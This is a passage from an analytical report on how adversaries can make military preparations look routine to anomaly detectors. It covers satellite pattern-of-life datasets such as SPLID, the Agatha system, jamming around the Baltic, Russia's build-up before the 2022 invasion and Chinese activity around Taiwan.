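Still, ν is not 1 for every state, because it measures only the share of observations that the state stages, and the state's ordinary routine counts as innocent data. An air force, for example, has to train, maintain its aircraft and wait out bad weather. Other users' traffic limits a web attacker's share, while a state's share depends on how much activity it has the resources to stage.

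In the airfield example, the adversary must raise the centroid from 40 to 50 to make 60 flights a day look normal, and the limit means that it must stage more than half of all days. If it stages 60% of them and the window covers a year, the shift takes about two and three-quarter years by Kloft and Laskov's formula. By the end it is flying almost 60 flights on most days, so it has to repeatedly carry out in public the activity that it wants the detector to miss. Average flying has risen by a quarter, which also increases fuel use and wear. The adversary has to keep staging days until the attack, because a one-year window drops all of them within a year after the staging stops.

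An analyst with a ten-year chart would notice the rise in flights even if the detector did not, and neighbouring states might reinforce their defences in response. These drawbacks make shaping a baseline through large exercises slow and conspicuous. They matter much less for activity that is easy to repeat. An extra radio transmission costs almost nothing, while an extra division in the field is expensive, so an adversary can stage a far larger share of the radio traffic in a baseline than of the troop deployments.

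## Satellite manoeuvres and radio emissions

A satellite carries limited fuel, so every manoeuvre its owner stages to influence a rival shortens its working life. Such a manoeuvre costs more to repeat than a radio transmission, but far less than an army exercise. It is also hard to hide, because ground-based radars and telescopes track satellites and the US military publishes the orbits of thousands of them. Years of tracking reveal each satellite's pattern of life, and researchers have trained programs to learn these patterns and detect changes.

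### Learning a satellite's routine

The best public example concerns geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays near the same longitude. But the Sun and Moon slowly tilt its orbit, and the Earth's uneven gravity pulls it east or west towards one of two stable points, at about 75° east and 105° west. Operators correct for this by firing the satellite's thrusters, which is called station-keeping.

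In 2023 a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced SPLID, the Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification Dataset. Siew, Solera and colleagues show in *AI SSA Challenge Problem* how much normal routines differ between satellites. Horizons 3E, which has electric thrusters, corrects its position twice a day. Galaxy 17, which burns chemical fuel, makes an east-west correction every week and a north-south one every other week. Nine days of tracking are enough to learn Horizons 3E's routine, but Galaxy 17's takes at least a month. A single satellite's routine can also be irregular. ArabSat 5A made its north-south corrections every 14 days, while the gap between its east-west corrections varied from 11 to 18 days. Ageing thrusters and operators' holidays also change the timing.

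Each satellite in SPLID has a reading every two hours for six months, or about 2,200 readings. The readings include the size, shape and tilt of the orbit, the satellite's position over the Earth, and its velocity. Experts divide this history into periods of consistent behaviour, such as drifting or station-keeping with electric thrusters, and mark each change between periods, when the satellite starts to drift, changes its drift, or begins station-keeping. They label east-west and north-south movements separately because the two can change at different times. In autumn 2022, for example, the satellite Horizons 2 began holding its longitude at a new station nearly two weeks before it began north-south station-keeping there.

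A simple program can find many of these moments without machine learning. It calculates the standard deviation of the satellite's longitude and orbital tilt over the past day, and marks the start of a drift if the variation exceeds the normal maximum for station-keeping satellites. In a test reported by Siew and colleagues, it found 106 of 125 such departures and raised only seven false alarms. It did much worse with satellites that were already drifting, where 239 of the 393 course changes it reported were wrong. However, many of the program's errors had the right time and only the wrong label.

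The threshold in this program comes from station-keeping satellites in general. A satellite that leaves its station every few months will therefore set it off every time. A detector that learns a separate baseline for each satellite would behave differently. Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier for Soviet announcements, also works for events that happen only some of the time. After k relocations in n months, it puts the chance of a relocation in the next month at

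(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For a satellite that has not moved in five years, the estimated chance of a move in a given month is 1 ÷ 62, or 1.6%. For one that has moved 15 times in that period, it is 16 ÷ 62, or 26%. If the detector flags anything with a chance below 5%, it will flag the first satellite's next move and ignore the second's. An owner can therefore make a satellite's moves look normal by moving it often.

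### What the SPLID competition measured

MIT ran a competition on the dataset in 2024, and 35 teams submitted programs. The training data contained 1,900 satellite histories, all but 30 of them simulated. The organisers first scored the programs on 162 histories, most of them also simulated, and then on 502, of which 296 came from two-line elements, the brief orbit summaries that the US military publishes. The score was

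F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed changes more than false ones. Siew, Solera and colleagues, in *Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification Challenge*, report that the winning team scored 0.95 on the first set and 0.81 on the second. The finalists had found between 58% and 87% of the changes in the first set to within 12 hours, but only 53% to 69% in the second. Two-line elements are updated less often than the simulated readings, and none of the finalists had thinned out their training data to match. The organisers think this may have contributed to the decline.

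Even the better score doesn't measure how well a program could provide warning. The winning team's program used readings from before and after each change, including up to 256 later readings, or about three weeks of data, to decide what kind of behaviour had begun. That delay is acceptable to an analyst reconstructing a satellite's history, but it is too long for an operator who wants to know why a foreign satellite has just left its station. The labels also describe only movement and propulsion, so a program with a perfect score could detect that a satellite had started drifting but couldn't explain why.

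### Agatha and simulated adversaries

In large constellations, a satellite's neighbours can also serve as the baseline for its behaviour. Slingshot Aerospace, an American satellite-tracking company, built a system called Agatha that works this way for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, between March 2023 and January 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA harnesses AI to keep tabs on space weapons, spy satellites*, Pentagon leaders worry that adversaries will hide spying or hostile satellites in constellations of thousands.

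Large constellations were too new to provide much training data, so Slingshot Aerospace simulated its own. Payload's *Slingshot Aerospace and DARPA’s AI Spy Satellite Solution, Agatha* describes 30 simulated constellations, each followed for two years, for a total of 60 years of data. The simulation also included the sensors observing the satellites and the errors those sensors would make. The company planted simulated bad actors among the satellites, as Axios' *New AI system hunts for satellites behaving oddly in space* (2024) reports, and trained Agatha on the resulting data.

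One of Agatha's methods is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse method starts with observed behaviour and works back to a reward that could account for it. It usually needs a record of the actions taken, but a foreign operator is unlikely to share its thruster commands. Witman, Olson and colleagues, in *Action-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Evaluating Satellite Similarity and Anomaly Detection*, therefore use only what an outsider can see. Their program sorts the observations into a small number of bins, 20 in their tests. It counts how often a satellite is in each bin and how often it passes from one bin to another, and gives frequent states and transitions a high reward. The difference between satellites i and j is then

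S = ‖Rᵢ − Rⱼ‖

where R is a satellite's list of rewards. A satellite that differs much more from its nearest neighbours than they do from theirs receives a high "interest factor", and an analyst can start with the highest.

This "reward" is essentially a summary of where a satellite spends its time and how it gets there. Witman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it need not have any formal relationship to the operator's real motives. Slingshot's 2024 announcement went further, presenting the technique as a way to find out the reasons and intentions behind satellites' behaviour. A year later its chief executive, Tim Solms, was more careful, saying "We don't attribute intent" in Via Satellite's *How Slingshot Aerospace's Agatha Tool Harnesses AI* (2025).

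Witman and colleagues tested the method on simulated constellations in low orbit. Fewer than 5% of the satellites in each had a different mass from the rest, as a satellite with a hidden extra payload might. Heavier satellites manoeuvred less often in this simulation. The researchers ran ten scenarios, making the difference in mass smaller and the constellation more varied, and counted how many of the satellites with a different mass were among the five or ten with the highest interest factors. The method worked very well when the difference was large and less well as it shrank. Dynamic time warping, an established technique for comparing sequences, did about equally well but took 15 to 20 times as long.

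Slingshot also ran Agatha on real commercial constellations, and the operators confirmed that the satellites it flagged differed from the others in hardware, mission or how they were operated. In one case, Solms said, Agatha's output pointed to two dead thrusters on one satellite out of 3,000. Checking only the flagged satellites can't show how many unusual ones Agatha missed, and none of the confirmed ones was hostile.

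Slingshot Aerospace's AI system, Agatha, had profiled more than 7,000 satellites by late 2024. The company's *Slingshot’s Agatha AI Identifies Outlier Satellite In Group of Chinese Reconnaissance Satellites* (2024) describes how Agatha singled out Yaogan 40-01C, one of a group of three Chinese satellites, mainly because its brightness changed differently from that of similar satellites. Analysts then found that the three were flying within 50 kilometres of each other, while other such groups were often spread over hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The company could not say whether the satellite was pointing in a different direction, had a different mission or was a new model.

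Training on simulated data gives protection because a foreign operator cannot poison a simulation by manoeuvring its own satellites. The designers also know which simulated satellites are hostile, and they can include events that have never happened, which addresses the shortage of real attacks to learn from. But the simulated hostile satellites behave as the designers imagine, and a real one may behave differently. The lower scores on real tracking data in the SPLID competition show that performance can fall even when nobody is trying to deceive the program.

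Simulation also protects only the training. When Agatha looks for an outlier in a real constellation, the other satellites supply the baseline, and their owner controls how they behave. Comparing satellites with their neighbours should still reveal a single satellite that changes its behaviour slowly, because the difference grows while the neighbours stay the same. It offers much less protection if the owner changes the whole constellation. Then ν, the share of the data that the adversary stages, is again close to 1, and the defender needs older records or other countries' satellites for comparison.

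### A failed attempt to find the war in orbital data

In 2025 researchers at Kansas State University studied whether Russian satellites had behaved unusually before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Their paper was withdrawn in January 2026, so its findings are not evidence of what Russia did. Its design is still worth examining because a warning service could easily make the same mistakes.

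The researchers used public two-line elements and compared several detectors, including an isolation forest, which flags observations that are easy to separate from the rest, and several kinds of autoencoder. They preferred an autoencoder of their own design. They trained a separate copy for each of 2,544 Russian space objects on data up to 23 August 2021, and counted an observation as anomalous if any of its six orbital elements exceeded the threshold. They reported that the anomaly rate rose more than fifteenfold in the six months before the invasion and concluded that Russian satellites had departed from their pattern of life.

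| Period | Part of the training data? | Observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 2021 | Yes | 0.19% |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | No | 3.01% |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | No | 27.83% |

The middle column suggests a simpler explanation. An autoencoder rebuilds the data it was trained on better than data it has never seen, so it would probably have flagged more observations after August 2021 even if Russia had changed nothing. The monthly figures fit this explanation. The detectors flagged 671 observations in August, most of which fell inside the training period, and 4,297 in September, the first full month outside it.

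The rate then kept climbing for two years, as it would with a fixed baseline. Orbits also change naturally, and between 2021 and 2024 the Sun was becoming more active, which expands the upper atmosphere and makes low satellites descend faster. The researchers instead interpreted the increase as a transformation in how Russia used space. Comparing other countries' satellites over the same months, or testing on a few months of 2021 held back from training, could have helped to separate these explanations.

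The choice of objects added to the problem. Most of the 2,544 objects could not have manoeuvred, because Russia had far fewer working satellites than that. One striking anomaly was a small university satellite whose number of orbits per day rose rapidly just before the invasion and into early March, as happens when a satellite is about to fall out of orbit. The researchers recognised it was an educational satellite but still presented it as an example of how the method could pick out objects worth investigating.

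The researchers' statistical test gave a probability of practically zero that the two six-month periods had the same anomaly rate. That is surely correct, but the test could not show whether Russian commanders or ageing detectors had caused the difference. It also treated the 1.7 million observations as independent, although successive readings of one satellite are nearly the same. The researchers had no record of real manoeuvres to check the detectors against. They tuned the detectors on labels from another statistical rule, which marked values far outside the middle half of the data as outliers.

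### Close approaches

Some satellites routinely behave in unusual ways. Over the past decade, Russia's Luch satellites have repeatedly moved close to other countries' satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and NATO has reported approaches to more than a dozen European communications satellites. Other Russian satellites stay near one target in low orbit. After shadowing the American satellite USA 326 since 2022, Cosmos 2558 released a smaller module that moved even closer, according to RFE/RL's *Matryoshka Satellites, Robotic Arms*. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes of anti-satellite weapons launched into low orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four into orbits matching those of US national security satellites.

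China has been practising close approaches on its own satellites. Between April and December 2024, three Shiyan-24C satellites repeatedly came within a kilometre of another Chinese satellite, according to *The US Space Force shares intelligence about threats to space systems*, a summary on a Ukrainian government site. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes Chinese approaches in geosynchronous orbit as increasingly sophisticated.

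Repeated approaches would make the next one less likely to trigger an alarm if the detector compares each satellite with its own history, because movement would become part of a Luch satellite's baseline, by the arithmetic given earlier. Repetition would make no difference to a detector that raises an alarm whenever any foreign satellite comes within a fixed distance. Neither the SPLID competition nor Witman's test included an operator who staged manoeuvres to change the baseline, so neither measured how quickly a satellite detector would adapt.

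The operators seem to have become more suspicious of Luch. *Repeated GEO Proximity Ops Expose Limits of Assumed Stability*, an article by Durrett for a company that sells satellite ground systems, quotes Lionel Biree, a researcher associated with the Paris Observatory. Biree says European defence organisations used to view the approaches as anomalies but now consider them deliberate interference or espionage. A single approach might have been an accident or a test, but a long series is hard to explain innocently.

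That suspicion may not help warn of an attack. If operators expect a Luch satellite to eavesdrop, they can explain its next approach as more spying, as easily as the Egyptian army's presence on the canal was explained as another exercise. A satellite sent to do damage may behave exactly like one sent to listen until very late.

Repeated approaches also reduce the time available to react. At a closing speed of one metre per second, a satellite 50 kilometres away takes about 14 hours to reach its target, but one allowed to settle a kilometre away takes 17 minutes. The module released by Cosmos 2558 presents another difficulty, because a newly released module has no pattern of life. DeAnna Burt, the Space Force's chief operations officer at the time, said it was the second such release from a Russian satellite that she and her colleagues had seen, so these releases now have a precedent too.

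Fuel limits how much of this an owner can afford. In May 2026 four Russian military satellites, launched the month before, moved into the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite that provides intelligence to Ukraine's armed forces, according to RUSI's *Checkmate?*. The Space Force, which lists them as Cosmos 2610 to 2613, calls the manoeuvres fuel-intensive. To turn an orbit directly through an angle, a satellite must change its velocity by

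Δv = 2 × v × sin(angle ÷ 2)

where v is its orbital speed. In low orbit v is about 7.6 kilometres per second, so a turn of a single degree takes about 130 metres per second. A geosynchronous satellite typically uses less than half of that for a whole year of station-keeping. Few owners would spend so much fuel over and over just to make plane changes look ordinary, which makes such a change a better indicator than a cheap one.

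Once a satellite has made the fuel-intensive move into another satellite's orbit, it can stay nearby for months on little fuel, because two satellites at the same height and tilt drift together. A detector with a short retraining window would raise an alarm at the move and then learn the new position as normal. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) comes with a public history of close approaches, and an analyst can use a record like that to see when a satellite first arrived, long after the arrival has dropped out of the window.

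### Navigation interference around the Baltic

Jamming satellite navigation is much cheaper to repeat than any of these manoeuvres. Navigation signals are so faint by the time they reach the Earth that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out over a wide area. It can also make receivers calculate a false position by imitating the signals, which is called spoofing.

Russian interference has become routine for aircraft around the Baltic Sea. Particle News' *global counterspace capabilities expand as jamming surges swf report finds*, a news aggregator's summary of the Secure World Foundation's report, says jamming is increasing both in wars and outside them. It mentions that the European Commission has cited Russian interference with Baltic aviation, and that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has condemned peacetime jamming by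 Russia and North Korea. These bodies treat the interference as a continuing abuse rather than as a warning of attack.

A high level of interference makes an increase harder to see. If the number of affected flights varies purely at random from day to day, its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so the size of an increase relative to normal variation is

extra flights ÷ √(usual flights)

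Suppose interference usually affects nine flights a day. Another 20 would be almost seven standard deviations above normal, and any detector would flag them. If it usually affects 400 flights a day, another 20 would be only one standard deviation above normal, which happens often. Real interference comes in bursts and varies more than this, so the increase would be even harder to notice. The adversary need not have planned the higher background, since jamming for other reasons raises it just as well.

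Russia has other reasons to interfere with satellite navigation. Drones often rely on it, so jammers can protect ports and bases from them. Interference may therefore increase because Russia expects an attack rather than because it is preparing one, and analysts can't tell which from a count of affected flights.

A change in the kind of interference would be more informative than a change in the amount. The interference might spread to a previously clear area, or begin to affect military communications or radar as well as navigation. Spoofing that pushed ships or aircraft consistently in one direction would also be more worrying than a general loss of signal. Each of these would matter more if it coincided with unusual ship or troop movements. In 1942 the British took the German jamming seriously only when it became continuous, a clue that is unavailable where interference already lasts all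 day.

A sudden drop in jamming would also deserve attention. Jamming can disrupt navigation for the jammer's own ships, aircraft and drones, so a force about to move might switch it off. An alarm set only for increases would miss the drop.

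## Russian forces before the 2022 invasion and Chinese forces around Taiwan

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice in less than a year. The first build-up, in spring 2021, ended without an invasion, which could have led foreign analysts to discount the second. Some officials did, but US and British intelligence did not, and their governments warned publicly of an invasion for weeks before it began on 24 February 2022.

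### Two build-ups and two exercises

In March and April 2021 Russia increased its forces in Crimea and near the Ukrainian border to about 100,000 troops, by most Western estimates, and called this a readiness check. On 22 April the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the check complete and ordered the units home. But he told the 41st Army, which had come from Siberia, to leave its heavy equipment near Voronezh, in south-western Russia, for an exercise that autumn. This meant the army could return faster, because soldiers can fly back in a day but tanks take much longer to cross Siberia by rail. The equipment remained visible to satellites all summer, so it became part of the baseline for judging later activity, whether or not Shoigu intended this.

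Russia held the Zapad-2021 ("West 2021") exercise in September 2021. It holds a Zapad exercise about every four years, and claimed that this one had 200,000 participants, a figure many Western analysts thought inflated. Afterwards, some of the 41st Army's equipment went to Yelnya, in western Russia, instead of home to Siberia, and more units arrived near Ukraine over the winter. In February 2022 another exercise, Union Resolve, brought Russian troops into Belarus, north of Kyiv. It was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the troops would stay. Four days later, some of them advanced on Kyiv.

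The spring 2021 build-up would have misled a detector that only counted troops. US officials put the number near Ukraine at about 100,000 at the end of January 2022, roughly the same as in spring 2021, and at 169,000 to 190,000 by 18 February. A detector set to raise an alarm at 30% above the spring peak would not have done so until February, giving less than four weeks' notice. One that compared the count with a long-run average would have raised an alarm months earlier, but it would also have raised one during the spring build-up.

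However, a Russian exercise in the North Caucasus had ended days before the war with Georgia in August 2008, and a snap exercise in February 2014 had coincided with the seizure of Crimea. Analysts who remembered these had less reason to be reassured by an exercise than Israelis did in 1973.

### What persuaded Washington and London

President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow at the start of November 2021 to warn against an invasion. A month later, US officials released an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops in early 2022. Many of those troops had not yet arrived, so the estimate cannot have come from counting them. Officials have since credited intelligence about Russian planning, much of it still classified.

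Russia's visible preparations then matched its invasion plan. Units came from as far away as the Pacific coast and stayed in the field through the winter. In late January, Reuters reported, citing US officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the border. The blood was stronger evidence of an invasion than another battalion would have been, because an exercise produces few casualties. Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report, so even the best-known indicator of the crisis was disputed at the time.

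French and German intelligence saw much of the same build-up but judged Russia's intentions differently. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but it did not deter President Putin. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Some European officials also distrusted the warnings because US and British intelligence had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The main French and German error was closer to Israel's "conception" of 1973, a theory of what a rational enemy would do, than to conditioning.

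Precedent mattered more in Kyiv, where President Zelensky told foreign journalists on 28 January that he saw no greater threat than during the build-up of the previous spring. He also had an economic reason to avoid alarm. He later told The Washington Post that warning the public in October would have cost Ukraine's economy $7 billion a month, or about $28 billion by the time of the invasion. If an early warning would have prevented $100 billion of losses, then by the rule used earlier for Israeli mobilisation, it would have been worthwhile only above a 28% chance of invasion. The threshold in the Israeli example was 1% to 3.5%. The cost is Zelensky's own estimate, which he gave while defending his decision, but it shows how a state whose economy depends on confidence can rationally wait for stronger evidence.

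Ukraine's forces moved some aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the attack, and Russia never achieved the strategic surprise that could have destroyed much of the Ukrainian army at the outset. Disguising the invasion as an exercise also hurt Russia, because many of its soldiers believed the story until the last day or hours and had little time to prepare for war.

### Claims that AI predicted the invasion

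Rhombus Power, an American company, says it also predicted the invasion. According to an Associated Press story published by Fortune (2024), the company used generative AI to predict a full-scale invasion four months ahead, with 80% certainty, for a US government client. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, had already described the warning to The National (2023) and said the analysis went down to the level of local business transactions. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite only the Associated Press story for the prediction.

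The evidence is thin. Neither the forecast nor the client's assessment of it is public. The forecast came four months before the invasion, in late October 2021, when US intelligence was already alarmed, so the software may have confirmed a warning rather than provided one. A single success is also weak evidence that the 80% figure was accurate. If the company issued ten such forecasts, about eight should have come true, and nobody outside the company can check the others. It would be most useful to know what the software predicted in April 2021, when a similar number of troops gathered near Ukraine and then went home.

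### Counting Chinese aircraft around Taiwan

China has not invaded Taiwan, so there is no invasion to test a warning against, but the public record of activity is much longer. Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft and ships, and reports how many aircraft enter its air defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. In TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*, Ben Lewis, who founded a project that tracks these flights, says that in practice Taiwan enforces the zone only east and south of the median line, an informal line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait.

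The longest series of yearly figures appears in a report covered by Taipei Times (2026). It shows flights rising from 380 in 2020 to 5,709 in 2025, with a jump from 1,738 to 4,734 between 2022 and 2023. Most of that jump comes from a change in what the series counts. The earlier figures match other counts of aircraft entering the zone, while the later ones match counts of all aircraft detected near Taiwan, which the ministry began to publish in August 2022. The table separates the two counts. *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024* (Ma and Tang, 2025) provides its figures for entries in 2023 and 2024, and *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) provides the 2025 figure.

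| Year | Aircraft entering the zone | All aircraft detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | Not published |
| 2021 | 960 | Not published |
| 2022 | 1,738 | Not published for the whole year |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 3,070 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | 5,709 |
| 2026, to November | No full count | 2,558 |

Entries barely changed between 2022 and 2023, so a detector trained on the mixed series would have learned a jump that never happened. The counts also differ between sources, so they are less exact than they look. *China sets new records in air-sea operations around Taiwan* (Kadidal, 2025) gives 3,615 entries for 2024, 18% more than Ma and Tang's count.

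The largest real change came in 2024. Lin and colleagues found that an average of 319 aircraft entered the zone each month from May 2024 to the end of 2025, more than double the average from January 2022 to April 2024. The monthly low more than tripled, from 64 in January 2024 to 209 after May 2024. The average number of warships also rose by 42%, to 221 a month.

Chinese flights near Taiwan in the first eleven months of 2026 were about half as many as in the same months of 2025, according to Connell's *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (2026). There were 294 flights in November, the most in any month of the year but 27% fewer than in November 2025. Crossings of the median line also fell, from 366 in October 2024 to 222 in October 2025 and 137 in October 2026, according to Connell's *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi swops fighter jets for diplomatic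 hardball to squeeze Taiwan* (2026) reports that no Chinese fighter came near Taiwan for seven straight days in March.

Activity at sea did not follow. Between six and eight warships a day stayed around Taiwan through most of 2026, much as before. Detections of coast guard and other government ships rose from at most 46 a month between January and May to 165 in October, then fell to 79 in November. On 1 June, Chinese coast guard ships asserted legal authority over open Pacific waters south-east of Taiwan's Orchid Island for the first time. By September, a fourth group of ships since June was patrolling east of Taiwan, and such patrols had become routine.

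The fall in flights would make a detector more sensitive to the next rise. If a detector raised an alarm when a month's flights exceeded the average of the previous eleven months by 30%, the January to November 2025 average of about 452 flights would put the threshold at 588. The 2026 average of about 233 would put it at only 302. A return to the ordinary level of 2025 would then raise an alarm, unless the detector's retraining window was long enough to include that year. China's many flights in 2024 and 2025 may have raised the baseline, but the fall since then has undone much of that effect for any detector with a short retraining window.

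### The large exercises

Besides the daily flights, China has held several large exercises, most of them soon after a political event it objected to.

| Date | Exercise | Preceding event or stated purpose | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Unnamed live-fire drills | US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei | Nearly 450 aircraft entered the zone that month |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai met Pelosi's successor | 259 aircraft entered the zone that month |
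| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | President Lai's inauguration | 46 warships over two days |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech | 153 aircraft |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | "Stern warning" to supporters of independence | 135 aircraft and 38 warships over two days |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | US approved $11.1 billion of arms sales | 27 rockets landed north of Taiwan |

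China's exercises around Taiwan came closer to the island. Several zones in Justice Mission 2025 reached well inside Taiwan's territorial waters, and Lin and colleagues write that the live-fire naval drills were nearer to the coast than ever before. A detector that counted only aircraft would not register this change, and it would have scored Strait Thunder-2025A below the exercise before it. A missile or landing craft that starts closer needs less time to arrive, so a defender can judge the remaining warning time better from distance than from the number of aircraft.

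China held no large exercise around Taiwan in the first half of 2026, the first such gap since 2022, according to Zhang (2026), *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*. It announced none in October or November either. It announced no exercise or patrol of any kind on 2 November, the busiest day of the year for flights.

### Paparo's warning

In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned that Chinese activity had made it hard to tell a large exercise from preparation for an invasion. "The fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning," he told a conference in Honolulu, according to Taipei Times. He said the situation was already "very close" to that point. He also called the manoeuvres rehearsals rather than exercises, and repeated this in May, Taipei Times reported.

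A rehearsal can shorten warning time even if nobody becomes complacent. If preparations for an attack take 60 days and the first 50 days look like preparations for an exercise, the defender has 10 days in which the evidence clearly points to an attack. The defender has fewer days if the exercise starts closer to the target or involves more of the invasion force. Taiwan's defence ministry said in October 2025 that China was improving its ability to launch a surprise attack. By August 2026, Taiwan's annual threat review described Beijing as more and more unpredictable and as strengthening its control over the air and sea around the island (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*, 2026).

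Paparo suggested AI as a "key tool" for detecting early signs of an attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe what such a tool might offer, including round-the-clock assessment of Chinese troop activity. They also found that the models best at predicting where something will happen, which users already apply to the Taiwan Strait, often predict no more than a week ahead. Such a model can recover days of warning time by processing images faster than people can, but faster processing can't distinguish an exercise from an invasion during the weeks when both involve the same movements.

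### Fishing boats with false identities

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to prevent collisions. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found several Chinese fishing vessels sending false AIS signals in Taiwan's waters. One posed as a Russian warship and another as a Chinese law-enforcement vessel. According to Taipei Times' *Frequent Chinese incursions testing Taiwan's readiness*, the institute thinks China is experimenting with such signals to "pollute Taiwan's information environment" and to test how Taiwan responds to different kinds of incursion.

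The second purpose would give China some of the feedback a foreign military usually lacks. China could learn which kinds of vessel attract attention by changing the false identity and watching whether Taiwan sends a ship.

The institute infers this purpose from the pattern of signals. Fishing crews also falsify their identities for their own reasons, such as hiding illegal fishing, although a crew trying to avoid notice would have little reason to pose as a Russian warship. Taiwan can expose these false signals more easily than a staged exercise, because radar or a patrol boat will show that the "warship" is a trawler. But each check takes time, and a detector trained on uncorrected AIS data would overestimate how common warships are in those waters. Chinese coast guard ships create the opposite problem when they switch AIS off and go missing from the data, as they did on two incursions near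 the Taiwanese-held Dongsha islands in October 2026.

### Coercion, training, signalling or conditioning

Ma and Tang argue that training explains much of the growth. The number of flights rose by only 8% between 2023 and 2024, but the share they count as crossing the median line rose from 36% to 60%. Their totals match other sources' counts of entries to the identification zone. China was mainly sending its pilots closer to Taiwan rather than flying more often, and Taiwanese fighters gave those pilots realistic opponents. The surge in busy days also began in April 2024, a month before Lai took office. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, similarly warns analysts against looking only for reactions to political events. Kadidal thinks the emphasis has since moved from training towards combat.

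Ma and Tang also predicted that flights into the zone would not increase much in 2025 unless China built new bases or improved its logistics, because they believed its air force near Taiwan was already at its peacetime limit. Entries then rose by 22%, so either the limit was higher than they thought or China raised it.

Training explains the drop in flights in 2026 less well. Flights stopped on 14 and 15 May, while President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and there were only 15 in the five days from 24 September, during and just after Xi's visit to Washington. There were none on 28 November, when Taiwan voted in local elections. Connell infers that China times its flights around diplomacy. Typhoons also stopped flights, so no single quiet day proves much, but bad weather doesn't explain a lull that fits a summit this closely. Zhang's report also mentions better relations with the United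 States as a possible reason for the drop.

Flights meant to coerce Taiwan can also serve as training and signalling. According to a report covered by Taipei Times (2026), China uses the flights to test deterrence and drain Taiwan's defences. Taiwan uses fuel and flying hours each time it responds to one. Coast guard patrols increased during a quiet year in the air, which suggests that China moved some of the pressure to sea rather than reducing it.

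The public evidence for deliberate conditioning is weaker. Nobody has published a Chinese equivalent of the Hamas plan of September 2022, and Paparo's warning was about what the exercises could hide, not why China held them. Signalling also conflicts with conditioning, because a signal has to stand out from ordinary activity, while conditioning depends on nothing standing out. Announcing an exercise with a name, a logo and a list of grievances is a poor way to lull a defender, as is halving the number of flights in a year.

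Even so, signalling can shift the baseline as a side effect, and China then has to come closer or add something new to make its point again. Small changes also become routine quickly. A Chinese military helicopter crossed the median line in July 2026, apparently for the first time, according to an expert quoted in *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Four months later, the list of aircraft on a routine patrol included helicopters. Whether or not China intends to condition Taiwan, its planners could use the resulting record, as Soviet planners in 1968 used years of truthful announcements.

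### Preparations that are hard to make routine

Flights cost less to repeat than much of what an invasion requires. China would have to carry a large army across at least 130 kilometres of sea, supply it and treat its wounded. A defender can give more weight to preparations that are expensive to repeat, but armed forces now rehearse parts of these too.

| Preparation | Why it is hard to make routine | How forces rehearse or disguise it |
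|---|---|---|
| Blood and field hospitals | Refrigerated red blood cells last about six weeks | Medical units train with small stocks |
| Civilian ferries and cargo ships | Owners lose income and passengers notice | Chinese ferries have carried troops and vehicles in landing exercises for years |
| Fuel and ammunition near the coast | It takes storage, transport and guards | Busy flying periods already require extra stocks |
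| Recalled reservists and cancelled leave | It disrupts work and many families know | Egypt repeatedly called up reservists before the 1973 war |

Keeping a wartime stock of blood near the coast all the time would be a burden, because an army would have to replace it almost nine times a year, using donations that hospitals need. Frozen blood lasts for years but requires special equipment to store and prepare. Ferries kept waiting for soldiers would lose revenue because they could not carry paying passengers.

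The counter-argument is stronger than these costs suggest if the defender records only whether something happened. By the rule applied earlier to satellite relocations, three exercises with ferries in five years would put the chance of another next month at 6.5%, and a detector that flags events with a probability below 5% would not flag it. An adversary would have the resources to rehearse almost any preparation three times.

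A defender can close most of this gap by measuring the scale of each activity. If exercises use ten ferries and an invasion needs sixty, no number of ten-ferry exercises will make sixty look normal. China would have to rehearse at nearly full size, withdrawing ships from many routes at once, and shipping companies, insurers and passengers would notice each time. A defender can also check how long the preparations last and whether they happen together. An exercise may need ferries for a weekend and extra fuel for a week, but China would have little reason to keep ferries, fuel, reservists and blood all ready for a month just for an exercise.

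Expensive preparations tend to give late warning because commanders have financial reasons to delay them. Reuters reported blood supplies near Ukraine only 27 days before the invasion, almost three months after CIA Director William Burns flew to Moscow.

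## Test launches and nuclear missile warning

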